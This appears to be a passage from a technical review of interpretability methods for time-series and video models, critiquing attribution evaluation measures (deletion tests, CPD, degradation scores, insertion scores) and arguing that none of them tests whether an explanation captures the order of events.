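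Removing the time windows hardly changed the score, while removing the short lists of variables cut it by 58–75%. The windows help by making the features easier to read. Without them and the grouping of variables by organ system, the features were much less coherent. Four clinicians gave a sample of 30 feature names average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. However, a language model had written these names, and much of the method's advantage in a comparison of written explanations came from them. Without the names, the method no longer clearly beat scores for single cells.

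*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the series itself, so it needs no access to the internal layers of the model being explained. The encoder turns a series into a few active concepts, and the decoder turns them back into a series. Training requires the rebuilt series to resemble the original and to get nearly the same prediction from the model. To measure how much some concepts matter, TimeSAE switches them off, rebuilds the series and records the squared change in the model's output.

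Oublal and colleagues compared TimeSAE with ten other methods by this measure. TimeSAE scored highest on three of five data sets. On one set of electricity data, it scored 2.12 and the next-best method scored 1.90. CounTS, an earlier counterfactual method, scored slightly higher than TimeSAE on heart recordings and on a new data set of long jumpers' movements. A large change in the output may mean that the concept mattered, or that the decoder produced a strange series without it.

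Two of the published tables give the same AUPR (0.741) and faithfulness score (2.12), one for the electricity data and the other for an artificial data set called FreqShapes. Identical results on such different data are unlikely, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

Both methods can link a feature to a period of time, but neither shows whether the order of two features mattered. The islands show that low blood pressure was relevant at hours 10 to 14 and a drug at hours 15 to 20, but not whether the model would have reacted differently if the drug had come first. They also contain no lagged links of the kind KARMA extracts. Oublal and colleagues include interactions between neighbouring concepts in TimeSAE's decoder, but these concepts are neighbours in the list of concepts, not in time. A single concept can still capture order if TimeSAE learns a whole sequence, such as a rise followed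 by a fall, as one pattern.

### Concepts in video

VTCD, or Video Transformer Concept Discovery, looks for recurring patterns inside video transformers. Within one layer, it groups features that are similar and close together in space and time. Each group forms a tube, a region that can follow an object from frame to frame. VTCD then clusters similar tubes from many videos into concepts. To rank the concepts, it masks random sets of them and measures how much the model's performance drops.

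A tube that follows a plate downwards shows more than separate heat maps for each frame, because it links the plate in one frame to the same plate in the next. But like a heat map that follows the plate, the tube doesn't prove that the model used the movement. VTCD averages the features inside each tube before comparing tubes, so the comparison reflects the order of the frames only if the features already encode it. Masking a concept removes it wherever it occurs, which tests whether its presence matters but not whether its order does.

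DANCE, from 2025, is a classifier built to be interpretable and to separate motion from context. It makes every prediction through named concepts of three types: movements, objects and scenes. A movement concept is a sequence of human poses, such as arms going up and then coming down. The object and scene concepts come from lists that a language model writes for each action. A user can then see whether a prediction of "tennis serve" depends on the swing of the arm, the racket or the court.

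Each movement concept in DANCE is a sequence, so raising the arms is a different concept from lowering them. The explanation therefore records order within a concept, but not the order of separate concepts. The approach also depends on a visible body, so it would suit sports clips better than first-person kitchen videos, which show little of the body beyond the hands.

### Changing a segment until the prediction flips

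A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that receives a different prediction. For a heart recording, it might show what the third beat would have to look like for the classifier to label the recording normal.

Native Guide (2021) starts with the most similar training series that the classifier puts in another class. It copies a stretch of that series into the original, beginning with the part that an attribution map marks as most influential, and lengthens the stretch until the prediction changes. CoMTE (2021) handles multivariate series by copying whole variables and looks for the fewest that change the prediction. If a recording has only one variable, CoMTE has to replace the whole recording, which is probably why it altered every cell of the heart recordings in the comparison with TimeX++.

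A flip shows that the segment's original content was necessary for the prediction, as long as the rest of the series stayed the same. Flips can reveal a difference between classifiers that Shapley values don't show. Suppose a recording has two irregular beats. One classifier raises an alarm if it finds at least one irregular beat, and another only if it finds two. With normal beats as the baseline, both beats get a Shapley value of 0.5 from either classifier. But replacing either beat with a normal one stops the second classifier's alarm, while the first classifier's alarm stops only when both are replaced.

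The conclusion holds only for the replacement used. If a copied segment doesn't fit its surroundings, the jump at its edges may cause the prediction to flip. Instead of copying real data, other methods use gradients or evolutionary algorithms to search for small changes. Zheng and colleagues warn that such searches can produce meaningless noise that exploits a weakness of the classifier. TimeX++ therefore lowers the preset chance of keeping a cell in the mask from 0.5 to 0.1 when it generates counterfactuals, which leaves fewer cells to change.

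Counterfactual methods of this kind replace content without moving it, so they do not normally test order, though they may reveal by accident that order matters. In the two-peak data of Lee and colleagues, the classes differ only in which peak comes first. Copying a downward peak over the upward one gives two downward peaks, which belong to neither class. To reach a real example of the other class, Native Guide would have to copy a stretch that covers both peaks. A user who compared the original series with the counterfactual would then see the peaks in opposite orders.

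## How temporal explanations are evaluated

Researchers usually evaluate attribution maps in one of two ways. They plant a signal in artificial data and check whether the map highlights it, or they delete the highest-scored readings and measure how much the model's output changes. The two tests can rank the same methods in opposite orders, and neither shows whether an explanation captures the order of events.

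### Planted signals and damaged series

The experimenter knows where a planted signal is, but a model may not use all of it. Suppose a signal fills ten cells, and a network learns to recognise the class from three of them. A map that marks only those three cells describes the network perfectly but has a recall of 30%. A map that marks all ten gets a perfect score, although the network doesn't use seven of them. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, raised this objection to the 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues. The benchmark's scores are valid only if the model uses the whole planted signal and nothing else.

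The same problem arises when experts choose the region that a map should highlight. Menadjiev and colleagues explained a model that detects a thickened heart muscle from a heartbeat and the patient's age and sex. Cardiologists mainly look at the QRS complex for this condition. When only parts of the heartbeat could receive scores, that region ranked first in 57.5% of 40 cases. When age and sex could receive scores too, the figure fell to 32.5%, because the model relied heavily on age. Including age and sex made the explanations more informative about the model, even though they agreed with the experts less often.

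A deletion test examines the model itself, but it may measure the effect of damaging the series instead of the effect of removing evidence, as in the earlier heart-rate example. The result also depends on which output the test measures. *TIMING* points out that a drop in accuracy depends on the correct labels as well as on the model. If the model relies on a misleading pattern, deleting that pattern can raise its accuracy, so a faithful map would appear to fail the test.

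ROAR, a method from image research, deals with damaged inputs by also removing the highest-scored pixels from the training images and retraining the network. Turbé and colleagues object that the retrained network may use different evidence from the network the user wanted to explain. They instead trained their networks on damaged series from the start, replacing up to 80% of the time steps with random noise in blocks of one to seven steps. They used the same kind of noise for the deletion test.

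One study compared six attribution methods on three types of network and three data sets. Shapley value sampling was best at identifying the most important readings in eight of the nine combinations of network and data set, including one tie. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values in another way, was the worst in all nine and did worse than random scores in four. The two methods estimate similar quantities, so the gap between them probably reflects estimation error more than any fault in Shapley values.

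No method's scores reliably measured how much each reading contributed to the prediction. A reading with a tenth of the total score did not necessarily account for a tenth of the prediction, so Turbé and colleagues recommend using the scores only to rank the readings.

Their procedure trains the model on inputs with random gaps, so it can't test a model that someone else has already trained. Their claim that any change in the output must reflect lost information is also too strong. The test places gaps where an attribution method scores highest, and the resulting pattern may still be unlike the random gaps used in training.

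### Effects that cancel out

Most deletion tests remove many readings at once, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a model gives a patient a 60% risk of death. One reading raises the risk by 30 percentage points and another lowers it by 30. Removing both leaves the risk at 60%, so a map that correctly ranks these two readings highest scores zero. A map that picks two minor readings, each raising the risk by 10 points, scores higher because removing them changes the risk by 20 points.

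*TIMING* therefore proposes removing the readings one at a time and adding up the changes. In the example, removing the first reading lowers the risk from 0.6 to 0.3, and removing the second returns it to 0.6, for a total change of 0.6. The two minor readings still give 0.2. The general measure, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), is

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow})-F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\big\rVert_1$$

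Here $F$ is the list of class probabilities, and $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the series without the $k$ readings that have the largest scores, ignoring their signs. The double bars add up the changes for all classes, so with two classes the totals in the example would double. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same formula but removes the readings with the smallest scores first:

$$\mathrm{CPP}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k^{\downarrow})-F(x_{k+1}^{\downarrow})\big\rVert_1$$

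A good map should have a high CPD and a low CPP.

The choice of test reversed the ranking of methods on the MIMIC-III intensive-care records. The table shows the share of predictions unchanged after removing 10% of the readings at once (lower is better) and the CPD for the top 50 readings (higher is better).

| Method | Predictions unchanged | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed score | 85.5% | 0.248 |
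| ExtrMask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by size only | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |

The two rows for integrated gradients use the same attribution scores, but one ranks readings by the size of the score and the other by the signed score. Ranking by signed score puts the readings that support the prediction first, so their effects add up instead of cancelling when they are removed together. This change alone made integrated gradients the best method in the table at changing predictions. Studies that ranked readings by size and removed them together had underrated the method.

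Integrated gradients had a higher CPD than the learned-mask methods ExtrMask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ on all six real data sets, whether the test replaced readings with zeros or averages. TIMING's lead is less secure, because it tied with GradSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, when the test replaced 10% of the MIMIC-III readings with averages. Both scored 0.250, and integrated gradients scored 0.243.

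The paper also warns that users can inflate CPD by alternating between positive and negative scores when they remove readings. A likely reason is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose a prediction starts at 0.5, two readings each add 0.4 to it and two others each subtract 0.4. Removing the two positive readings first takes the prediction to 0.1 and then only to 0. Removing the negative ones then takes it back to 0.1 and 0.5, for a total change of 1.0. Removing the same readings, with the same scores, in alternating order moves the prediction between 0.5 and 0.1 four times, for a total change of 1.6.

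CPD also counts every change in the prediction as evidence of importance, including changes caused by damage to the input. If removing one reading creates a jump and removing its neighbour smooths it out, both changes add to the total. The measure may also disadvantage learned masks. A nearly binary mask gives many of the readings it selects almost the same score, so the order in which the test removes them is partly arbitrary.

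Methods that locate planted signals well don't always score well on CPD. On the artificial data with switching variables, ExtrMask and ContraLSP located the planted cells best, but their CPDs were only 0.174 and 0.158. TIMING had a CPD of 0.208 and integrated gradients 0.196, although both missed more than half of the signal. The two scores alone can't show whether the model ignored part of the signal or CPD undervalued the masks.

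### When one class produces the whole score

A deletion test can also work for one class and fail for another. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five attribution methods on four data sets and two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime. They explained up to 300 series per class, removed readings in steps of 2% until half were gone, and compared six kinds of replacement, including zeros, noise and local averages. They also tried constant values from −2 to 2.

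Their measure, the degradation score, compares removing the most important readings first with removing the least important first:

$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{least}}-q_i^{\text{most}}\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of the predicted class after $i$ of the $m$ removal steps. A score near zero means that the order of removal made little difference. Baer and colleagues also subtract a penalty for differences in score between classes. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between their average scores. If the sample has equal numbers of both classes, the adjusted score is the lower of the two averages.

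For InceptionTime on FordA, a set of industrial sensor recordings, occlusion had an average degradation score of 0.205 when zeros replaced the readings, but its adjusted score was −0.001. One class therefore averaged about 0.41 and the other about zero, so a single class produced the entire result. The adjustment also lowered the score for integrated gradients from 0.173 to zero. For ResNet on a set of household electricity recordings with seven classes, it lowered the occlusion score less, from 0.271 to 0.226, although averaging over many pairs of classes can hide a large difference between two of them.

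Baer and colleagues suggest that a classifier may associate the replacement value with one of the classes. For example, a fault detector might treat a flat line as normal. Replacing readings with zeros would then overturn a prediction of "fault" but strengthen a prediction of "normal", however good the map was. This could help explain an earlier result they cite. Schlegel and colleagues tried 16 kinds of replacement and, on most data sets, changed the predicted class of at most 60% of the series.

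The mix of classes in a test set can therefore determine how good a method looks. With class averages of 0.41 and zero, the same explanations of the same model score 0.37 when 90% of the test series belong to the responsive class and 0.04 when only 10% do.

A low degradation score for one class may mean that the map is worse for that class, or that the deletion test is less reliable there. Planted signals can help separate these explanations because their location is known. Baer (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, uses artificial series to compare planted-signal and degradation scores class by class. If a map locates the signal equally well in both classes but its degradation score is high in only one, the deletion test is the more likely cause of the difference.

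### Mask size and insertion scores

Vasu and colleagues argue that insertion tests can favour large masks when the masks are binary. A binary mask for video marks each pixel as important or unimportant, but doesn't rank the pixels within each group.

Suppose a small mask covers 10% of a clip's pixels and a larger one covers the same pixels plus another 40%. The insertion test restores the shared pixels first, so both curves start identically and reach, say, a confidence of 0.6. The test then restores the larger mask's extra pixels, which gradually raise the confidence to 0.8. For the small mask, it restores the remaining pixels in an arbitrary order, and Vasu and colleagues assume that these add nothing until the whole clip is back. If the extra pixels raise the confidence at a rate of at least $\sigma$, the larger mask's lead in the area under the curve is at least

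$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\,(a_2-a_1)^2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the fractions of the clip that the two masks cover. With a rate of 0.5, this gives a lead of at least 0.04. The full lead in the example is 0.14, because the larger mask stays 0.2 ahead for the rest of the test.

The assumptions of this proof are hard to reconcile. It assumes that pixels outside the small mask add nothing, but also that some of them raise the confidence for the larger mask. If those pixels contain useful evidence, the small mask left some of it out, and part of the larger mask's lead is justified.

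The published scores also don't follow mask size closely. On EGTEA Gaze+ with the TSM classifier, a single mask that kept 20% of the pixels had an appearance insertion score of 0.81. The two-mask method kept 12% and scored 0.75, while extremal perturbation kept about 50% and scored 0.70. Size can give a mask an advantage, but size alone doesn't explain these results.

Vasu and colleagues prefer deletion scores. They prove that these scores don't depend on mask size if the smaller of two masks already covers all the evidence. But a good deletion score doesn't guarantee that a mask has kept enough evidence. With TSM on Something-Something V2, their method had the best motion deletion score, yet the frames it kept preserved the prediction in only 13% of clips. A fair comparison needs deletion and preservation scores, along with the size of each mask.

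Insertion and deletion scores can also be used as training targets. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a network to produce maps of images that maximise the insertion score. At each training step, they keep a random number of the highest-ranked pixels, mask the rest and reward the network if the image classifier's output stays close to the original. They also report good results on other measures, such as how stable the maps are. However, a high insertion score is less informative when the method was trained to achieve it.

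They also show that insertion and deletion can be redundant. Their version of deletion removes the least important pixels first and tracks the change in the output. If both tests use the same filler, the areas under the two curves add up to exactly 1, so the second score adds no information. In practice, researchers often use blurring for insertion and a constant for deletion, so part of any disagreement between the two scores comes from the fillers.

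### Neutral and realistic replacements

Menadjiev and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement affects the ranking of methods. Their method, GRAIL, divides a series into named regions, such as the parts of a heartbeat, and describes each by features such as its height or slope. To remove a region, GRAIL uses a generator to replace it with a plausible one that fits the surrounding signal. It then calculates Owen values, a form of Shapley value for grouped features, so that the scores of a region's features add up to the region's score.

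They tested GRAIL and 12 method variants with two kinds of replacement, one from GRAIL's realistic generator and one neutral. The neutral replacement is not designed to resemble a real recording, much like the fillers most other methods use. For each, they calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the model's response to removing each part. A correlation of 1 means that the scores put the parts in exactly the right order. The table compares the best of the other methods with the better of two versions of GRAIL, one that is given regions and one that finds its own.

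| Data set | Realistic: GRAIL | Realistic: best other | Neutral: GRAIL | Neutral: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial series | 0.87 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.57 |
| Artificial series with extra variables | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Heart recordings (MIT-BIH and QT) | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Heart recordings (LUDB) | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| FordA | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
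| Wafer | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

The ranking of explanation methods depends on whether the test uses realistic or neutral replacement. GRAIL leads on all six data sets with realistic replacement and on none with neutral replacement. Menadjiev and colleagues write that it still leads on real data with neutral replacement, but their results contradict this. The choice of replacement also affects other methods. On the artificial series, the same integrated gradients maps had a correlation of 0.57 with the model's responses to neutral replacement and −0.29 with its responses to realistic replacement.

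Menadjiev and colleagues warn that a test favours methods that remove evidence the same way the test does. They make this point about the neutral replacement, but it applies equally to the realistic one, which uses the same generator that GRAIL uses to calculate its scores. GRAIL's lead on the test with realistic replacement is therefore partly due to this shared generator.

It is also unclear how realistic the generator is. Menadjiev and colleagues checked how often real observations fell within the ranges the generator predicted and found that its uncertainty was poorly calibrated, particularly on the data where GRAIL had its best results. The samples were also small, at 20 to 100 series per data set. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that GRAIL is the most faithful method, although it is strong evidence that the choice of replacement can determine which method scores best.

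### Perfect scores without order

None of these measures tests whether an explanation captures order, as models B and C from the earlier example show. Model B outputs 1 if a recording contains both a rise and a fall, while model C also requires the rise to come first. The table gives each model's results for a recording with a rise, a fall and two flat stretches, and a map that gives 0.5 to each event and zero to the flat stretches. These results hold if the filler doesn't create a new rise or fall.

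| Measure | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall for the planted events | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Output as deletion removes the rise, then the fall | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Output as insertion restores the rise, then the fall | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| CPD for the two events, using the single output | 1 | 1 |
| CPP for the two flat stretches, using the single output | 0 | 0 |
| Degradation score over two removals | 1 | 1 |
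| Correlation between scores and responses to removal | 1 | 1 |
| Output after swapping the rise and the fall | 1 | 0 |

The map scores perfectly on every measure for both models. A more accurate replacement or a better way of adding up the changes wouldn't help, because none of the measures reorders the events.

Turbé and colleagues designed artificial data that require a model to use time, but even these don't test whether it uses order. Each series has six variables, two of which contain a sine wave lasting 100 time steps, and the class depends on whether the sum of the waves' frequencies exceeds a threshold. A model has to measure how fast each wave repeats, which it can't do from single readings. It doesn't need to know which wave comes first, because their order doesn't change the sum.

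A test with planted order would need classes that contain the same events and differ only in the order of those events. The two-peak data that Lee and colleagues used to test classifiers are a good starting point. The gaps between events should be equally long in both classes, because otherwise a model could use the spacing to tell the classes apart. Each pair of events should also fall at a random place in a long recording, because otherwise a model could, like model D, check only which half of the recording each event is in.

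The test would also need models whose use of order is known. The simplest choice is a pair of formulas like B and C, which agree on every recording with the rise first. For a trained network, the experimenter would have to swap the events to check whether the network uses their order. Swaps can damage a series, so a control should move both events by the same amount without changing their order. If this also changes the output, the network is reacting to something other than order.

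The explanation could then be scored on whether it predicts the result of a swap withheld from the method. An ordinary attribution map would do no better than chance at distinguishing B from C. A method that reports the effect of order separately could get a perfect score.

The same task would suit a user study, in which people look at an explanation and predict what the model will do when two events swap places. The four clinicians who rated Yeo and colleagues' feature names judged whether the names made sense, not what the model would do. Turbé and colleagues consulted clinicians to choose a heart condition for their example but didn't test whether the maps helped anyone. Menadjiev and colleagues say the most important open question is whether their explanations are useful to experts, and they plan to run a user study next.
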